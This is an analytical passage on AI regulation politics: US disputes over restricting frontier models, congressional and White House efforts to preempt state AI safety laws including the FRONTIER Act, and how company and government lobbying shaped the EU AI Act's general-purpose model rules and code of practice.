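Two other disputes show that AI companies can lose badly in Washington, though neither is about a safety rule. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. PPC Land reports that a judge blocked the ban in March and that an appeals court let it proceed in April while the case continued. Anthropic wanted more limits on AI than the government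 did, so the dispute is not evidence of tough regulation. The Federal Trade Commission has also begun investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies over "unfair or deceptive" practices. The investigation includes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, so it is hard to read as simply a crackdown on developers.

These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry controls its regulator. A defender of the capture theory could reply that Trump punishes companies he dislikes and spares his favorites. Anthropic's treatment fits this reply, and Hindustan Times suggests that sporadic executive action would let Trump go easy on firms such as Nvidia. OpenAI's treatment fits it less well, because officials restricted its model even though the company had reportedly supported Trump's order and its president is a major donor to a super PAC that shares the White House's opposition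 to state AI laws. Donations and access may give companies more influence over general rules than over how officials respond to a particular model they think is dangerous.

Some executives at frontier AI companies came to regret the lack of rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report in which they called the administration's improvised oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Their companies were lobbying for a federal framework at the time, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Still, *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) makes a similar complaint, that officials intervene company by company with few published standards. Senate Democrats claimed in August that the confusion was driving American businesses to cheaper Chinese models (Gioino, 2026). If they are right, the lack of rules is causing some of the harm that Trump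 wanted to prevent by avoiding regulation.

An invented example shows how executives could change their minds about rules without changing what they want. Suppose a written rule would delay every model by 30 days. Without the rule, most models face no delay, but officials sometimes panic and hold one back for 180 days. If an executive thinks the chance of this is 5 percent, the expected delay without the rule is nine days, and opposing the rule makes sense. After seeing officials restrict two leading companies in a month, the executive might raise the chance to 25 percent. The expected delay is then 45 days, and the rule looks better. The expected delays with and without the rule are equal when the chance is one in six. A company that has promised customers a release date will prefer the rule at an even lower chance, because it can plan for a fixed delay.

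Blocking a rule can thus leave companies under informal control if officials already have other powers and still fear the danger that the rule addressed. Both were true in June, when officials decided that Fable 5 was dangerous. The order did not settle what to do with a model that failed its vetting, so they used export law, which Congress did not design for reviewing AI models.

The canceled signing did not cause the June restrictions, though. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review. If Trump had signed it on May 21, they would have had until July 20, weeks after the government acted against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A signed order would also have left the same export powers in place. The argument is stronger for later decisions. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but chose not to publish it. The self-regulatory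 draft also stalled. By the time of the reported weekly sign-offs, the government had had months to replace improvised decisions with published criteria.

Officials may prefer informal requests to written rules. Janet Kelly of the Alliance for a Better Future says that the White House wants to avoid "a big rule book" that the next administration could misuse, which is close to what Sacks told Trump in May. But a future president who wants to control AI companies will not need a rule book if weekly approval by phone or email has become normal. Companies can comment on a published rule before it takes effect, and courts can review it. A company that objects to an unwritten request must decide whether to refuse the officials who will judge its next model.

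## Congress, the states and the attempt to override state laws

A company that loses in a state legislature can ask Congress to override the state law. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law takes priority over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. A developer that has to hire auditors in Illinois from 2028 could gain more from one preemption clause in a federal statute than from years of lobbying in the state capital.

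Floor preemption displaces only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. The technology industry and the White House have mostly wanted broader preemption, which displaces stricter state laws too. In 2025 they began a serious effort to get it, but Congress had not passed any version by December 2026.

### One rulebook or fifty

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects if businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption only half as much as CCIA assumes, and the extra revenue shrinks in proportion,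 the total falls to about $320 billion.

The estimate is a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law, and they cover subjects as different as deepfakes and workplace surveillance. The California, New York and Illinois laws put duties on a few developers, not on the businesses that would adopt their products, so they probably slow adoption very little.

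The cost of following many state laws depends on how much they differ. Suppose one frontier law costs a developer 10 units to follow, and each similar law in another state adds 1. Following three laws then costs 12 units, and following fifty costs 59. If the laws differed so much that each cost the full 10, following fifty would cost 500. The three existing laws are closer to the case where laws are similar because they share a compute threshold and a revenue test, although their reporting deadlines and audit rules differ.

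At a debate in December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complained of a real conflict in some online safety laws, which require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thinks such conflicts hurt small businesses most. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia replied that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted, and that they could test approaches for Congress to copy.

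In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI says he thinks a federal law could do things that state laws can't. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules against this, whereas a federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones. He also notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework so general that it reveals little.

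Bullock opposes broad preemption because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress overrode state laws and then failed to update its own, the country could be left with 2026 rules while models became more dangerous.

### The moratorium and the defense bill

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, which the House passed in May. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation requires. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, led the effort in the Senate.

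Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the moratorium. So did groups that campaign for children's safety online. In the Senate, Cruz's main Republican opponent was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness, unless those laws placed an undue burden on AI systems. Child-safety advocates feared that companies would use this condition to attack the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out the moratorium.

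The 99 votes to remove the moratorium exaggerate the opposition to it. Two days before the vote, Cruz still thought a compromise could save the moratorium, and he voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost. The vote is good evidence that the moratorium lacked a majority, but not that 99 senators opposed every form of preemption.

Trump revived the idea in November, when he asked House Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation into the annual defense bill or pass it separately. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said they were considering the defense bill, which many legislators consider must-pass. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes the consumer group Public Citizen, which listed social conservatives, parents' rights groups and medical professionals among the opponents. Some Republicans wanted to exempt state laws on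 children and fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, but party leaders left the ban out of the defense bill.

Both times, supporters tried to attach preemption to a bill Congress needed to pass for other reasons. An unpopular measure can become law this way without a separate vote. This approach also leaves little time to agree on federal rules to replace the state ones. Bullock describes the moratorium as offering "essentially nothing" in place of the state rules.

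### Pressure without a statute

After Congress refused a second time to override state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers "onerous". States on that list would lose access to the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program that isn't needed to build networks.

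Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order canceled no state laws, so a state could keep enforcing its law until a court stopped it. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia resisted the administration's campaign. But a state may still change its law to avoid a lawsuit or keep its broadband money, even if no court has struck the law down.

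Colorado may have done so. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not frontier safety. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

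The lawsuits probably helped people in Colorado who already wanted to weaken the law. Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order.

The evidence of White House influence is better in Utah. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, used the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law and would have required large developers to publish safety plans. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue and required plans to protect children who use popular chatbots. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill had no opponents in its House committee but died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring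 it back.

The letter is a likely cause of the bill's failure because it went to a leader of the chamber where the bill died, though nobody has published an account of how Utah's senators would have voted without it. The word "unfixable" also suggests that the White House objected to any state regulation of frontier AI, since it could have requested amendments if it had disliked only particular clauses. Such a letter has more influence on the president's own party. In Illinois, where Democrats control the government, legislators passed a stricter frontier law a few months later.

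The administration has kept looking for ways to override state laws without Congress. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's original act as preempted wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

### What Congress offered in return

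On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, states would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. These exceptions addressed some of the Republican objections to the moratorium. But the proposal opposed a new federal AI regulator and relied on existing agencies and industry-led standards, so it offered little to anyone who wanted frontier safety rules.

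Blackburn released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the same month. It would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, and it included two bipartisan bills, one on children's online safety and one on AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn had helped to defeat the moratorium, but she would now accept some preemption in exchange for federal versions of the protections she had wanted to save.

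Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced the cyber abilities of its Mythos model. Their draft of June 4, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, Obernolte accepted binding duties for large developers, including outside audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office also lists $100 million a year for CAISI, more than six times its current budget.

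Supporters and critics disagreed about how many state laws the freeze would reach. Trahan's office said it would cover the three frontier safety laws, a California law on disclosing training data, and parts of another on labeling AI-generated content. Bullock expected courts to apply it to more laws, because they tend to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A court could similarly strike down a child-safety rule for chatbots if companies could follow it only by retraining their models. Bullock thought the draft had the best federal safety rules anyone had proposed, but would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause.

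The draft divided both parties. Two Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, supported it, but the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Fiefia, who later called three years "a lifetime in AI", wrote with 202 other state lawmakers that the technology industry would use the freeze in court against state laws.

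Two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft. They were apparently willing to accept audits and large fines for frontier developers in order to stop the states from regulating development.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. The table compares the two versions, using the summaries from Trahan's office and a close reading of the bill in the Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026).

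| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No expiry date |
| Developers that need audits | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
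| Audits | Every six months | Every year, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce secretary can suspend a model |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report breaches of federal AI law | No protection |

The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in several ways. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. The spending test covers laboratories that have raised billions but sell little, which New York's law mostly does not cover. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed organization to judge whether their precautions are good enough, which the Illinois audits do not assess. The Canary Institute estimates that about five companies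 are that large.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the secretary of commerce halt the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

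No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. This limit might appeal to companies after the June export directive, which gave Anthropic no hearing. But officials could try to avoid it by giving another reason, such as export control.

Section 9(b), the preemption clause, bars only "new" obligations, but the sponsors' summary names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of its targets. The Canary Institute found a more serious problem, which is that the preemption does not depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency rules, states would still be unable to replace them.

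Narrowing the preemption won over some critics of the June draft. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had questioned the earlier clause, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted changes. In late July, Trahan's office published praise from nine organizations. CCIA, which had spent months asking for a national standard, was not among them, though this doesn't prove that it opposed the bill.

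When Trahan introduced the bill, she praised it for giving developers "a single, clear national standard", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Her November 19 proposal for floor preemption gives up much of that uniformity because it would let states set stricter rules than the federal law. A federal limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day limit, but a state could require reports within 48 hours. Developers would pay to comply with the federal law, and pay more for each stricter state.

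Courts may also struggle to decide which laws are stricter. A state law might have higher fines than the federal one but cover fewer companies. A judge might reach a different answer by comparing the laws as a whole than by comparing them clause by clause. But a floor would probably solve the problem the Canary Institute found, because if a court struck down the federal duties, almost any state duty would be stricter than what remained.

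Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science. Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December.

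The bill will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again, if the House and Senate do not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### Why preemption failed while state bills got weaker

In the states, companies mostly wanted clauses removed from bills that had not yet become law, and a single governor could make that happen. To override state laws, they needed majorities in both chambers of Congress, usually including 60 senators. A bill can be blocked at many stages in Congress, which protects companies from a strict federal law but also protects state laws from being overridden. A lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom warns in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that delay makes preemption even harder, because states keep adopting different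 laws that a federal statute would have to displace.

The moratorium also drew more opposition than an amendment to a state bill does. Removing the audit clause from New York's RAISE Act mattered mainly to people who follow AI safety, but the moratorium threatened laws on children, musicians, fraud and consumer protection, and it was simple enough for voters to understand. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would therefore predict that companies have more success lobbying over the details of a bill than openly trying to cancel dozens of laws.

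Support from a Republican White House did not overcome these obstacles, partly because governors and state legislators have their own powers to defend. Allison would expect even a governor who dislikes regulation to oppose preemption for that reason. Fiefia and the Republican governors did not need money from safety groups to oppose it.

Supporters of preemption also offered almost nothing in exchange until June 2026. They gained Democratic sponsors once they accepted binding safety rules, which suggests that they had failed earlier partly because they asked for too much. But Trahan says Mythos persuaded her to act, so the new danger may have mattered as much as the concessions.

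Deadlock in Congress has repeatedly defeated developers that want a single national rulebook, but it has helped those that mainly want to avoid regulation by sparing them federal audits and emergency orders. The July version of the FRONTIER Act helped distinguish the two groups because it combined uniform rules with strict ones. Companies that objected mainly to conflicting state laws had good reason to support it, so a company that asked for a national standard and then opposed the bill probably cared more about how strict the rules were.

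## How European governments and companies changed the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, because it regulated uses of AI. It banned a few uses, put strict rules on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and barely regulated most others. A model that can screen applicants, write poems and explain chemistry doesn't fit this scheme well, since its developer can't know what customers will do with it.

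Lawmakers had noticed the problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Members of the European Parliament were debating general-purpose AI by that summer, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The Council adopted its position on December 6, too soon for ChatGPT to have shaped it much. Its text applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the details later. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023) that Parliament and the Council had both postponed the question.

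ChatGPT made it harder to postpone a decision on general-purpose models. In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. By June, Parliament had settled on a new Article 28b for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. These models would not automatically count as high-risk, but their developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Researchers at Stanford University found that existing developers mostly fell short of Parliament's requirements, so complying would have required substantial changes.

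### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests. The company argued that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was not itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exceptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions, and permission to update models quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment.

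Parliament's June text left out the amendment and exempted systems that only assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights. But OpenAI's paper probably did not decide the matter on its own, because Benifei and Tudorache made their similar proposal six months after OpenAI sent the paper. Whatever persuaded Parliament to drop the idea probably happened in the spring of 2023, when lobbying was intense. Members registered 67 meetings on AI in March alone. But Google and Microsoft were making much the same argument as OpenAI, and conservatives such as Voss already opposed the proposal.

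After June the negotiations moved to closed trilogue talks. Corporate Europe Observatory used a request to the Swedish government to obtain papers that companies had sent to member states during these talks. Meta's paper was 134 pages long and copied the layout of the negotiators' working document, with a column for the company's preferred wording. The table compares some of the companies' requests with the Act as adopted.

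| Request | Company | Did the Act match it? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems not high-risk by default | OpenAI | Yes |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly; the strictest duties apply only to them |
| No special tier for the most capable models | Google | No |
| No references to independent experts | Microsoft | Yes, in the duty to evaluate models |
| No disclosure about copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta | No |
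| No labels on AI-written text | Google and Microsoft | No |
| Energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Mostly; developers document energy use |

The change to the requirement for independent experts made the Act much easier for companies to follow, because it lets them evaluate their own models. Microsoft asked for this change, and in August 2023 the US government also suggested to European officials that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

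Microsoft's request to regulate only the most capable models is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Microsoft made the request in a paper it sent to governments on October 13, four days before journalists reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models, so it probably had inside information. If so, it was asking for something close to what negotiators were already discussing, and it would have appeared to succeed even if nobody had read its paper. Google unsuccessfully asked the negotiators to reject the tier.

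### The three-government paper and the December compromise

During the talks in November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. The three governments then wrote in a joint paper that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to TechInformed. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being, instead of untested legal rules.

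It is unclear what "mandatory" meant here. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes voluntary commitments that would bind large and small companies once they signed. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first, which left open the possibility of adding them later. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that developers would publish technical information about their models and a European body would draw up guidelines.

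Parliament insisted on duties in the law itself. On November 28, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure. The final round of talks began on December 6. The next day, while talks continued, the law professor Philipp Hacker told a briefing by the Science Media Center (2023) that negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models. The negotiators agreed on the whole Act on December 9.

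The compromise has two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must meet basic duties, with exemptions for open-source models. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must also evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote shortly before Parliament's final vote that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded the threshold.

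| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Duties in the law | Codes of conduct | Duties in the law, with codes of practice for the details |
| Coverage | All foundation models, with extra duties for generative ones | Large and small developers of foundation models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk |
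| Risks | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Publish results of bias studies | Assess and reduce systemic risks, upper tier only |
| Evaluation | Involve independent experts | No outside evaluation reported | Test the model, upper tier only; outside experts not compulsory |
| Documentation | Technical documentation and instructions | Model cards, including intended uses | Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model |
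| Training data | Summary of copyrighted data | No duty reported | Summary of all training content, plus a copyright policy |
| Serious incidents | No duty in Article 28b | No duty reported | Report them, upper tier only |
| Fines | Yes | None at first | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The governments got much of what they wanted for models below the threshold, because the remaining duties mostly concern documentation and copyright. Parliament kept most of the substance of its proposal for models above it. The Act also went further than Article 28b by adding incident reports and extending the training data summary beyond copyrighted material.

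The three-government paper and the adopted Act both rely on codes that companies can choose to sign. Under the governments' plan, a company that refused to sign would have had no duties under the code. But under the Act, the duties apply to every developer, and a code is one way to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign must prove its compliance in some other way.

Negotiators also delayed sanctions. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. This delay resembles the governments' idea of starting without penalties, except that the Act set a date for fines to become possible.

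### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Critics of the three-government paper usually blame two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both were trying to build models that could compete with American ones and had unusually good access to government for their size. Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, a little over two months after the company was founded in April 2023. Mistral then opened a lobbying office in Brussels, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

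President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that something he had said one week led to a government announcement the next. This is the most direct claim of influence in the French case, but Polu had reason to be proud of his access, and he didn't connect the announcement to the AI Act.

Cédric O, the former minister who lobbied for Mistral, left office in May 2022. As minister for digital affairs, he had called for more regulation and said he would accept different AI rules in Europe and the United States. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would put disproportionate costs on companies developing foundation models. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on a government committee advising on generative AI. French senators criticized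 O's conflict of interest, and his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million.

In sworn testimony in May 2026, O said that his positions had not changed one iota (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He supports strict rules for risky uses and for very large platforms, but thinks it makes no sense to regulate a model based on how much computing power was used to train it. He also regretted the delay to the Act's high-risk rules, although those rules would burden his new company, which sells AI education products to parents. That makes it harder to dismiss his views as purely commercial.

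His account of the Act is less convincing. He told the inquiry that the provisions he objected to appeared in September 2023, but Parliament had adopted its duties for foundation models in June. The September date may be more accurate for the compute threshold. He also said that developers above the threshold must request authorization, whereas the Act requires them to notify the Commission. He worried about small companies, but few small companies could have paid for 10^25 operations in 2023. His concern may become more reasonable as training gets cheaper.

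Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its contacts included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat where he met the whole government. Lobbying papers obtained by the watchdog LobbyControl show that the company wanted the Act to regulate AI applications but not the models. The three governments later took the same position.

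We can't tell from the matching wording where the governments got the argument. OpenAI had used it before releasing ChatGPT, Microsoft repeated it to the Commission in March 2023, and the Commission had based its own 2021 proposal on how AI is used.

### What the governments wanted for themselves

Ministers had their own reasons to oppose duties on foundation models. In April 2023, before the meetings counted above, an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible on AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. In a briefing released through FragDenStaat, a freedom of information platform, German officials warned that without domestic foundation models, German companies could become locked in to foreign suppliers and trained researchers could leave. They listed Aleph Alpha's Luminous among the country's relatively successful models.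 France also wanted a national AI industry.

In late October, Habeck met French and Italian officials and technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation. He called for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose AI. Italy then signed the joint paper, although neither start-up was Italian. This suggests that the paper did not depend entirely on lobbying by a country's own leading company, though Italy may have followed its larger partners.

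In December 2022 the Council, where all three governments sit, agreed to put some high-risk requirements on general-purpose systems, which suggests that the governments had not always opposed such duties. Agreement was easy then because the Commission would settle the details later and neither France nor Germany had much of a foundation model industry to protect. By November 2023, France's Mistral had raised €105 million and Germany's Aleph Alpha had raised $500 million.

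Lobbying and industrial policy are therefore hard to separate. The start-ups may have changed policy just by appearing to be credible competitors, because that gave governments national champions to protect. Their meetings probably helped by giving ministers arguments and a concrete example of who the rules would hurt. Hall and Deardorff would call this a subsidy to allies. The evidence fits that account better than one in which two small companies turned reluctant governments against regulation.

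Party loyalty explains the dispute poorly. Habeck was a Green, but he opposed the strict duties that Green members of Parliament wanted. Tudorache, who led Parliament's negotiations alongside Benifei, belonged to the same political group as Macron's party. Politicians with similar party ties took opposite sides depending on whether they worked in a national government or in Parliament, as Allison's theory predicts.

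Much less is publicly known about disagreements between ministries in Berlin or Paris. An economy ministry has more reason to worry about investment than a justice or culture ministry, so one might expect them to split. Aleph Alpha met Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, who represented all three parties in the German coalition, and this may have helped it prevent a split there. But a list of meetings doesn't show what each minister wanted beforehand, so it can't establish that the company helped one ministry defeat another.

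### Mistral's agreement with Microsoft

Mistral had argued that Europe needed its own AI companies to avoid depending on American ones. In February 2024, less than three months after the December compromise, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million and host Mistral's models on Microsoft servers. Some critics concluded that Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, and the Commission said it would look into the partnership under competition law.

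The suspicion is understandable because people involved in the negotiations noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making the case against the duties. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also said later that the investment talks had taken "some months of work". From this, Bertuzzi (2024) concluded in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying to soften the Act.

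The overlap shows that Mistral had a relevant business interest it did not disclose publicly, but not that Microsoft directed its lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the duties, and €15 million was only a seventh of its first funding round. The two companies' known positions also differed. Microsoft's October paper accepted rules for the most capable models, while the governments that Mistral had lobbied opposed legal duties for any foundation model.

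The deal is stronger evidence against the industrial argument. Ministers had defended weaker rules as a way to make Europe less dependent on American technology, but their leading French example soon turned to an American company for computing power and customers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reports that Aleph Alpha, their German example, had moved from developing frontier models to business services, including adapting other companies' models. Compliance costs are unlikely to have been the main reason for that move, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect.

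### Why three large governments still had to compromise

France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent of the EU's population, so they needed only one more state to block the Act in the Council. But they could not have passed their own version without Parliament.

If the talks had failed, the governments would have lost the rest of the Act, including the exceptions they wanted for police and national security, and Parliament would have lost its protections against high-risk uses. A delay could have left the Act to a new Parliament with different priorities, because the next European elections were due in June 2024.

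An invented example shows why the result could be light binding duties instead of codes alone. Suppose each side would lose 5 points if the Act failed. Parliament would lose 7 points by accepting codes alone, so it would rather let the Act fail. With light duties, Parliament would lose 2 points and the governments 3, so both sides prefer them to failure. If the governments persuaded Parliament that it would lose only 4 points by accepting codes alone, they could hope to get them. A lobby can therefore fall short if it wins over national ministers but not Parliament.

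Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it unanimously in May. France, Germany and Italy thus voted for binding duties they had opposed six months earlier. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis attributed late improvements to "a lot of work". Their satisfaction suggests that the duties were light for their companies, though it doesn't show that their lobbying was the reason.

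How successful the companies seem depends on which earlier text the Act is compared with. Unlike Parliament's June text, the Act spared most models from risk assessment and made outside evaluation optional. But it also gave every developer of a general-purpose model duties that were not in the 2021 proposal, as Dür and his colleagues' study of EU lobbying would lead one to expect.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves it to a code of practice to specify which tests to run and how much risk is acceptable. Parliament had less power over the code, which did not need another parliamentary vote. After December 2023, a company that wanted easier duties could gain more by influencing the code than by trying to reopen the Act.

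## The EU code of practice and the delay of the AI Act

Most of the practical detail in the AI Act's rules for frontier developers comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. For example, the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets a two-day deadline for incidents that affect critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signing the code is optional, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

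Only the Commission and a board of national officials have to find the code adequate. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information about their models' energy use, but the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. A member of Parliament asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could decide only whether the code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry.

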